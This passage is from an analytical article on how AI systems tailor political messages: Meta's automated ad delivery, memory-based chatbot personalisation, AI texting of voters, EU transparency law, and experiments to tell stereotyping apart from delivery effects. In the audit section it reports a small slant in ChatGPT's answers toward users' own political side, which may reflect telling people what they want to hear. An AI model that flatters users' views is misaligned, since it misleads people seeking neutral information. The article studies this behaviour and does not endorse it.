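The marketers' experience with the tools is mixed. One said that Meta's tools for making ads consistently did worse than the outside systems he used, though some of its other automation had improved results. An executive at another agency hadn't found any client willing to let Meta's AI change its ads freely. A third agency put 60% to 70% of its Meta spending into Advantage+ campaigns, but complained that the campaigns spent too much on poor placements and on groups that rarely responded. Meta replied that automation works better for most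 advertisers and that the company doesn't penalise those who opt out. None of these accounts comes from an independent experiment.

Of the three targeting decisions, the software has most clearly taken over delivery. When an advertiser leaves the audience open, the software also largely decides how to divide the public. It can do this without named groups such as "women over 65" by predicting each person's response to each version of an ad. People and software share the tailoring. People usually supply the main ideas and approve the material, while the software produces variations and chooses which one each person sees.

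This is closer to a campaign that tests its messages than to a chatbot that predicts what older women like. If older women click more on an appeal about heating bills than on one about grandchildren, the software can choose appeals based on those clicks instead of a stereotype. But it can do so only if a person or a model has already written the appeal about heating bills.

Automation also makes existing records less informative. If a political advertiser selects all adults in Ohio and lets Meta's software decide who sees each version of an ad, the Ad Targeting Dataset will list only "all adults in Ohio", even if the software shows each version to a much narrower group. The archive's figures on who saw the ad can reveal a skew, but if they combine several versions, they can't show which version a given group, such as older women, saw.

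### Chatbots that remember their users

A chatbot with a memory can tailor its answers without anyone naming a group. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built two simple versions of such a system to study how people respond to it. In one, a model summarised a person's earlier conversations, and the researchers added the summary to the chatbot's instructions before the next session. In the other, a model turned survey answers into a short description, for example by rewriting a score of 4 out of 5 as "often stays on task". In both versions, the personal information reaches the chatbot as text, much as "woman, over 65" does in a campaign's prompt, but this text is more detailed and the user may not realise that it is there.

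The effects on people were limited. The 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Most changes in how they saw it came from repeated use, whether or not it was personalised, although there were some differences in how they sought advice and shared information. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found in another experiment that the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that didn't tailor its explanations to the user's background.

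*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examined how ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations affects its answers to political questions. In the last four days before the November midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers didn't give this to ChatGPT, which could only infer it from earlier conversations.

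The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Suppose two answers without memory typically differ by 0.4 points on a scale of political slant. If an answer with memory and one without differ by 0.5 points, only the extra 0.1 points comes from memory.

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which ones used memory. Memory increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on this scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly under 0.1 points, towards the user's side.

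The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 ChatGPT answers to questions asking for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial differences in tone or sources.

These results are preliminary, and the researchers expect that some numbers may change. The shift is small, the sample is only 160 people, and AI judges may share the biases of the model they are judging. The audit may also miss some of the personalisation, because ChatGPT often still has access to a user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

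The audit measured slant in the information ChatGPT gave when nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. Its answers shifted towards whichever side the user was already on, whereas a campaign would try to move both Democrats and Republicans towards its own candidate. This shift could happen without any political aim. If someone often asks about farm prices, an answer focused on farm policy may also happen to favour that person's party. The published results don't show how much of the slant comes from such relevance and how much from ChatGPT telling people what they seem to want to hear.

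No public archive holds these answers. A researcher who queries the model through a company's programming interface gets answers without a real user's history, so the Princeton team had to use people's accounts. To protect their privacy, participants could read every answer first and hide personal details. Each audit depends on finding volunteers and has to take place while the question is still topical.

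### Campaign texts written by AI

In 2026, American campaigns began using language models to text voters on a larger scale. A campaign gives the model material it has approved and instructions for engaging voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Convos, one company that sells this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many, as Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

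A person almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The campaign therefore still decides whom to contact, while the model tailors the replies to what the voter writes, which is better information than a demographic label. If a woman over 65 asks about her heating bills, the model can answer her question without guessing whether she cares more about her grandchildren.

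The largest documented example is from Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Over 10,000 people, or about 0.9%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

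Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both figures could be correct if people received several texts each, or if many of the responses were requests to stop.

Convos tells campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations voters raise most often, according to Deseret News (2026), and campaigns can use this in later messages. But if only one voter in a hundred replies, those who do may be unusually interested or angry, and a campaign that adapts to them could misjudge everyone else. The campaign also doesn't learn whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell whether the texts helped.

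Outsiders see very little of this. Wisconsin Public Radio could quote the opening message because someone had shared it. Companies in the business say their clients prefer not to be identified, partly to keep their methods from competitors and partly because they don't know how the public would react. North Dakota and California require a campaign to tell voters in its first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, but this doesn't give anyone else access to the conversation. Twenty-nine states ban political deepfakes or require campaigns to disclose them, but Deseret News notes that these laws don't cover how a chatbot describes a candidate.

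### What European law puts on record

The European Union goes much further with its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, each ad needs a label that shows who paid for it, what it cost and which audience the advertiser targeted, if any.

The European Union regulation on political advertising requires companies that provide political advertising services to keep records for seven years. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026) explains that journalists, election observers, civil society groups, political actors and approved researchers can request these records. Anyone who uses personal data to target or deliver political ads online must have collected the data directly from the person,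 with that person's explicit consent to this use. They must also explain the main logic of the targeting, including any use of AI, and assess the risks to people's rights every year.

In practice, the records are still incomplete. The Commission launched only a pilot version of its public repository of online political ads in October 2026, and some major platforms have limited or closed their own archives of political ads in the EU. The civil liberties organisation Liberties found that Hungary hadn't designated an authority to enforce the rules as of January 2026. It also notes that paid political posts by influencers don't have to go into the repository. Existing archives can also lack useful information. In a preliminary finding reported in The Brussels Times' *TikTok's ad register not transparent, says European Commission*, the Commission criticised TikTok for not providing enough information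 on the ads' content, the users targeted or who had paid.

The law fits some of these systems better than others. A political ad needs a label even if a model like AdLlama wrote its text. An ordinary ChatGPT answer about an election probably isn't covered, because the regulation deals with messages that someone would typically pay for. A company that a campaign pays to text European voters probably is covered, because the definition of a publisher covers any medium. But labels and repositories suit a fixed message that many people receive. If a model writes 10,000 different conversations, a copy of the opening text would show almost nothing of what voters were told.

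Without the full set of conversations, a researcher can't check whether a model writes differently to men and women or whether its choices resemble a campaign's earlier ones. A journalist can't find out whether pensioners received promises of lower energy taxes while students received promises of higher spending. If 20 voters share their screenshots, a reporter may be able to prove that one answer was false, but 20 conversations that people chose to share can't establish how often this happened or to whom. The company that runs the system could search its logs, but it would have to be willing to publish what it found.

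## Experiments that would tell the two apart

Ad archives and screenshots can show that older women and young men received different messages, but not why. To find out, an experimenter has to change one part of the process at a time, such as the group named in the prompt or the platform's delivery settings, and see whether the difference remains.

### Four explanations

If an appeal about grandchildren goes to older women and gets more clicks than other appeals, there are at least four possible reasons:

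- *Repeated stereotype:* the model wrote about grandchildren because its training text often links them with older women.
- *Copied campaign practice:* the model learned from advertisements that professionals use this argument for this group.
- *Sound estimate:* the model correctly predicted which argument would persuade older women.
- *Selection by delivery:* the platform showed the appeal to people who click a lot, so its results say little about the text.

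The first three can explain differences in wording, like those in *Who Gets Which Message?*, while the fourth can only explain differences in who saw an ad and how they responded. The fourth is easy to confuse with stereotyping because ad delivery often follows stereotypes too. *Into the Unknown* cites a study in which ads for science and technology jobs went mostly to men, although the advertiser wanted a gender-neutral audience.

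More than one explanation can be true at once. Some stereotypes are accurate, and campaigns may have based their practice on them. The explanations still make different predictions:

| Experiment | Stereotype | Campaign practice | Sound estimate | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show both ads to the same mix of people | Any effect of the text remains | Any effect of the text remains | The advantage remains | The advantage disappears |
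| Swap the two groups' texts | Persuasion falls only if the stereotype is accurate | Persuasion falls only if the practice works | Persuasion falls | No prediction |
| Choose a group that responds against the stereotype | Text follows the stereotype | Text follows what campaigns do | Text follows the group's real responses | No prediction |
| Name an invented group | Text is generic | Text is generic | Text is generic | No prediction |
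| Add surprising response data to the prompt | Text changes little | Text changes little | Text changes to fit the data | No prediction |

### How the worse ad can win

Advertising platforms offer A/B tests, which randomly divide an audience in two and make each half eligible to see a different ad. Only eligibility is random, because the platform still chooses which people in each half see the ad. If it chooses different kinds of people for the two ads, which is called divergent delivery, the result combines the effect of the ad with the effect of the choice.

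Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that it can reverse the result. In their invented example, an audience consists of "Poets" and "Quants", and an advertiser compares an ad that stresses words with one that stresses numbers. The lift is the extra response that an ad causes, compared with not seeing it:

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among Poets | 12 | 8 |
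| Lift among Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants' share of the ad's viewers | 42% | 74% |
| Average lift in the test | 20 | 24 |
| Average lift if Quants were 57% of both ads' viewers | 23 | 20 |

The words ad works better on both Poets and Quants, but the numbers ad wins the test because the platform showed it mostly to Quants, who respond strongly to either ad. The numbers ad's average is 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29, or about 24. The advertiser can't correct for the skewed audience because the platform doesn't report who is a Poet and who is a Quant.

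A reversal can happen only if the two ads are similar and some people in the audience respond much more than others. Running a test can make a reversal more likely, because the platform has to show the weaker ad to somebody and looks for the people most likely to respond. In an ordinary campaign, it might stop showing that ad.

The platform can add a holdout group for each ad by randomly withholding the ad from some people who would otherwise have seen it. This gives a fair estimate of each ad's effect on its own viewers. But the two ads still have different viewers, so comparing the estimates doesn't show which text is better.

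Braun and Schwartz found differences in delivery when they tested 14 ads for the City of Detroit in 2018, most of them for city jobs. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads with a male patrol officer. This gap is small, but gender is one of the few traits that Facebook reports, so the audiences may have differed more in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

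None of this matters to a campaign that only wants to know which ad will do better on the same platform with the same settings. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, Braun and Schwartz advise such advertisers to keep using the tests. But a campaign that wants to learn what persuades older women, perhaps for a printed letter, shouldn't rely on these tests.

### How common the problem is

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, had access to data that outsiders lack. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. They compared the people who saw each version of an ad on 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age and number of friends, and on 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to describe a user. The table shows how many of these comparisons differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common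 threshold for a meaningful difference:

| Type of test | Tests | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An ad against a holdout group | 3,204 | 0.2% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 22% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for traffic | 16,035 | 29% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for conversions | 8,173 | 14% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for awareness | 612 | 5% |
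| Awareness tests with one image per ad and about one view per person | 3 | 0% |
| Older tests that met the same strict conditions | 17 | 3% |

"Matched settings" means that both ads had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding. In the full set of A/B tests, many advertisers had deliberately given the two ads different settings, so their audiences would be expected to differ. Chance also contributes to the 22%. Some tests had as few as 30 sampled views per ad. At that size, two random samples from the same population would differ by more than 0.2 standard deviations in about 44% of comparisons. But 25% of the differences were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance, which means that much of the problem is real.

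The goal matters because a platform seeking clicks or purchases has to predict who will respond. It has less reason to choose among users if the goal is to reach as many people as possible. Burtch and colleagues recommend maximizing reach, with manually chosen placements and the same budget, bid, schedule and audience for both ads. They also advise comparing the ages and genders of the two ads' viewers. If any difference is more than 1.5 times its standard error, other characteristics are probably unbalanced too.

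Braun and Schwartz are more sceptical and call claims that certain settings ensure balance "at best, conjecture". They point to an earlier experiment that aimed for reach but still got unbalanced audiences. Burtch and colleagues reply that this experiment let Meta choose the placements. They don't claim that their own settings always work, and 20 strictly configured tests are too few to show that, but the results show that an experimenter can greatly reduce the imbalance.

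*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes an experiment that went further by trying to show an ad to everyone in its audience, which would leave the platform nobody to select. The researchers promoted posts about environmental justice to people in chosen ZIP codes and varied which comments appeared underneath. Their 72 ads reached 1,054,015 people at about $150 per ad. By their most conservative estimate, they reached over 95% of the potential audience, and the share of men was between 52.2% and 52.5% in all four conditions. However, the ads had identical text and images, so Meta's software would probably have delivered them similarly anyway. Varying the text would be a harder test.

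### Crossing text with delivery

To separate the contributions of the writing and the delivery, a researcher can vary both. In this example, the audience for a clean-energy campaign is women over 65. Half of the ads use generic text and half use text that a model tailored to the group. For each kind of text, half of the ads aim to reach everyone (equal delivery) and half aim for clicks on a small budget (optimised delivery). The platform randomly assigns each woman to one of the four combinations. The invented results are clicks per 1,000 viewers:

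| | Equal delivery | Optimised delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 20 | 22 |
| Tailored text | 21 | 33 |

Starting from generic text and equal delivery, the contributions are:

- text alone: 21 − 20 = 1
- delivery alone: 22 − 20 = 2
- interaction: 33 − 21 − 22 + 20 = 10

Together they account for the whole increase from 20 to 33. The interaction is the part that appears only when tailored text and optimised delivery are combined. If a campaign always optimised delivery, its data would cover only the right-hand column, and an analyst might credit the tailored text with 11 extra clicks, even though the text adds only one under equal delivery.

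Different kinds of women within the audience could explain this. Perhaps half of them often post about their families and half rarely do. The tailored text is about grandchildren, and the two halves respond like this:

| | Often post about family | Rarely post about family |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000, generic text | 25 | 15 |
| Clicks per 1,000, tailored text | 36 | 6 |
| Added support for clean energy, either text | 1 point | 3 points |

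With equal delivery, both texts reach the two halves equally. With optimised delivery, the women who often post about family make up 70% of the generic text's viewers and 90% of the tailored text's. The tailored text then gets 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 6 = 33 clicks per 1,000. But these women are harder to persuade, perhaps because most of them already support clean energy. The average gain in support is:

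| | Equal delivery | Optimised delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Tailored text | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

So tailoring and optimisation together raise clicks by 65% and lower the average gain in support by 40%. Clicks rise because the platform has found the women who fit the stereotype, even though the tailored text persuades neither kind of woman better than the generic text does. The campaign may conclude from the clicks that older women in general want to hear about grandchildren, and write more ads about them. A model trained on such clicks, as AdLlama was, could also come to write more of these ads for older women.

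The experiment therefore has to measure attitudes as well as clicks. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), a study of ads on X, treats its click rate of 1.04% as an upper limit on how many people followed an account, because people had to click the ad before they could follow. Clicks don't set an upper limit on persuasion, since someone can read an ad and change her mind without clicking. To measure persuasion, the researcher could survey viewers and a holdout group for each of the four combinations.

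The researcher would need about 315,000 viewers for each text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 21 clicks per 1,000. Detecting the interaction of 10 clicks per 1,000 would require only about 7,300 viewers for each combination. Real click rates may be much lower. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, only 0.24% of people clicked on the link, and at that rate, detecting a 10% increase would require about 680,000 viewers for each text.

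Attitudes are harder to measure because many people don't answer surveys. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting the fall from 2.0 to 1.2 points would take about 31,000 answers from each of four groups: the viewers and the holdout group for each combination. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce this number.

If an ad's advantage disappears under equal delivery, that is evidence that the advantage came from selection by delivery. If it remains, the text itself matters. The experiment can't show why the model chose that text. It also can't separate the effects of who sees an ad from those of when and where it appears, since changing the goal from reach to clicks may change all three. Using several texts of each kind would make the result less likely to depend on one unusually good or bad message.

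Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute for such an experiment. Bär and colleagues, for example, classified each ad's text as positive, negative or neutral. These categories may not distinguish an appeal about grandchildren from one about heating bills.

### Swapping the texts

A survey experiment can remove the platform altogether by randomly assigning the texts. A model writes one message for women over 65 and another for men aged 18 to 24, and half of each group reads the message written for the other. Some experiments on false targeting already do something similar with individual profiles. For messages m₁ and m₂, written for groups g₁ and g₂,

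matching effect = ½ [P(m₁, g₁) + P(m₂, g₂)] − ½ [P(m₁, g₂) + P(m₂, g₁)]

where P is again the average attitude change. Both groups need to take part, as these invented figures show:

| | Older women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Message for older women | 5 | 4 |
| Message for young men | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a model writes one message for older women and another for young men. The first has an effect of 5 points on older women and 4 on young men, and the second has an effect of 3 points on older women and 2 on young men. The matching effect is ½ (5 + 2) − ½ (4 + 3) = 0, because the first message works better by two points on both groups. An experiment with older women alone would find only that their own message worked better, which could be mistaken for successful tailoring.

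A clearly positive matching effect would be evidence of a sound estimate, but also of copied campaign practice that works or a stereotype that happens to be accurate. An effect near zero would be evidence against a sound estimate, unless the two groups respond alike. Detecting an effect of one point would take about 4,900 people in each of the four cells, or 19,600 in total, more than twice as many as in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. As in the comparison with campaign copy, the researcher should also remove phrases such as "ladies 65+".

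### Groups that contradict the stereotype

To separate the three explanations for the text, a researcher needs cases where each predicts a different argument. For example, most people might expect older women to care about grandchildren, while campaigns mostly send them messages about health and a survey experiment finds that messages about heating bills persuade them best. The researcher would then have the model write many messages for older women without specifying the argument. Messages about grandchildren would support the stereotype explanation, messages about health would support campaign practice, and messages about heating bills would support a sound estimate of what persuades these women.

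*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* contains a similar test, although it involves survey answers instead of persuasion. People often associate loneliness with old age, but in a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or older. The researchers asked models to answer the loneliness questions as a person of a given age, and separately to estimate how a whole age group would answer. The table gives older adults' average score minus younger adults', on a scale from 3 to 9, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra:

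| Country | Real people | Terra answering as one person | Terra estimating the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | −0.23 | −0.95 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +0.65 | −0.85 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +0.39 | −0.59 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | −0.47 | −0.69 |

When Terra answered as one person, it wrongly portrayed older adults as lonelier in Italy and Poland. When it estimated loneliness across the group, it got the direction of the age difference right in all four countries and came very close in France and Italy. Mistral Small 4 reversed the real pattern in three countries when answering as one person, while DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction right in all four.

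The errors fit the stereotype, but the researchers say their design can't show that the stereotype caused them. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the results. In France, Terra's result ranged from −0.82 to +0.50.

A persuasion experiment should ask the model to write a message for older women and, in a separate conversation, to predict which argument would persuade them most. If the model correctly predicts that an argument about heating bills would work best but still writes about grandchildren, it has useful information that it doesn't apply.

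One case wouldn't be enough, because a model could choose the best of three arguments by luck. With 20 cases, random choices would be right about seven times on average, and 12 or more times only about 1% of the time. Finding out what persuades each group is expensive. Distinguishing two arguments whose effects differ by two points takes about 2,450 readers per argument, or 147,000 readings for 20 cases with three arguments each, though one person could read about several issues. Researchers could save money by reusing large experiments such as the climate study that Li and Ji analysed. However, if the model's training text included the results, a right answer might only show that it had memorised them.

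Another useful test is whether a model predicts group differences that don't exist. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with simulated survey answers, separating effects of a person's role, which the human data support, from effects of gender, which they don't. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people what inkblots and abstract art brought to mind, then had other people and two small models predict the answers of groups such as men and women or Republicans and Democrats.

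People's own answers hardly differed between groups. A language model used to identify each person's group from the wording of their answers was right 46% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy rose to between 57% and 79% when people predicted the groups' answers. It was between 71% and 99.9% for predictions by GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, which included large group differences that were almost absent from people's own answers.

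This is strong evidence that models can produce group differences that aren't based on a sound estimate. But the instructions falsely stated that research had found such differences, which probably encouraged both people and models to exaggerate. Both models are also old and small by late 2026 standards. A persuasion researcher could run a similar test on an issue where the same argument works best for every group, without suggesting that the groups differ.

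### Invented groups and response data

A model has no stereotype of people who don't exist, and its training data contains no advertisements aimed at them. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) studies general statements about groups using invented names, including "zorvish", "slubrack" and "dunfamese", which an experiment could reuse. If a model writes differently for the Zorvish and the Slubrack when given only their names, the difference comes from chance or from the sound of the names. Rotating several names would reveal such differences.

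Invented groups become more useful when the researcher also supplies or withholds data about how the group responded to earlier messages. The same data can go into a prompt about women over 65 and a prompt about the Zorvish. These invented results show the share of messages that mainly argue from family:

| Response data in the prompt | Women over 65 | The Zorvish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% |
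| Heating bills worked best | 35% | 5% |
| Family worked best | 95% | 90% |

The model uses the data, since family's share for older women falls from 70% to 35% when the prompt includes data showing that heating bills worked best. But with the same evidence in the prompt, family is still 30 points more common for older women than for the Zorvish, and that gap measures how much the words "women over 65" still affect the output.

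Some of the gap could be reasonable, because a good forecaster with response data from only 50 people would combine them with what it already believed about older women. Data from thousands of people should almost eliminate the gap. The prompt should present the data as a table of past results without telling the model to follow it, since the model might then just be obeying the instruction.

This experiment needs no human readers. About 300 messages per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and a researcher could repeat it cheaply for many models and issues. A large effect of the label would be evidence of a stereotype or of copied campaign practice, but the experiment can't distinguish between them, because both disappear when the group is invented. It also can't show whether the messages would persuade anyone.

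Existing simulations suggest that response data could make a difference. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated people based on demographics alone reproduced simple effects but not three-way interactions, in which an effect depends on two other characteristics together. Those interactions appeared only when the prompts included real survey answers. Writing for "women over 65" may require knowledge of such interactions if age changes which arguments work on women but not on men.

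Models given only demographics can also exaggerate effects. In one experiment in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, a Qwen model simulated how people respond to different ways of framing the news. With only demographics in the prompt, its pattern of effects correlated with the human one at 0.85, but its average effect was 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for humans. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that differences in effects between people, which matter for tailoring, also varied from model to model.

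Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a person's answers about three images and asked it to predict that person's answers about a fourth. The false group differences didn't appear, although the predictions still varied less than people's real answers. However, these prompts didn't name a group or ask for a prediction about one, so the result doesn't show that supplying data would prevent the false differences when a prompt names a group such as "women over 65".

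The last step tests whether the data improve persuasion. Older women would read either a message that the model wrote from the label alone or one that it wrote with accurate response data. Detecting a one-point advantage would take about 9,800 readers per version. If the data help, the model didn't already have a sound estimate of how older women respond. If they don't, the model may have had one, or the available arguments may all work about equally well. The earlier responses to each argument would help distinguish these two explanations.
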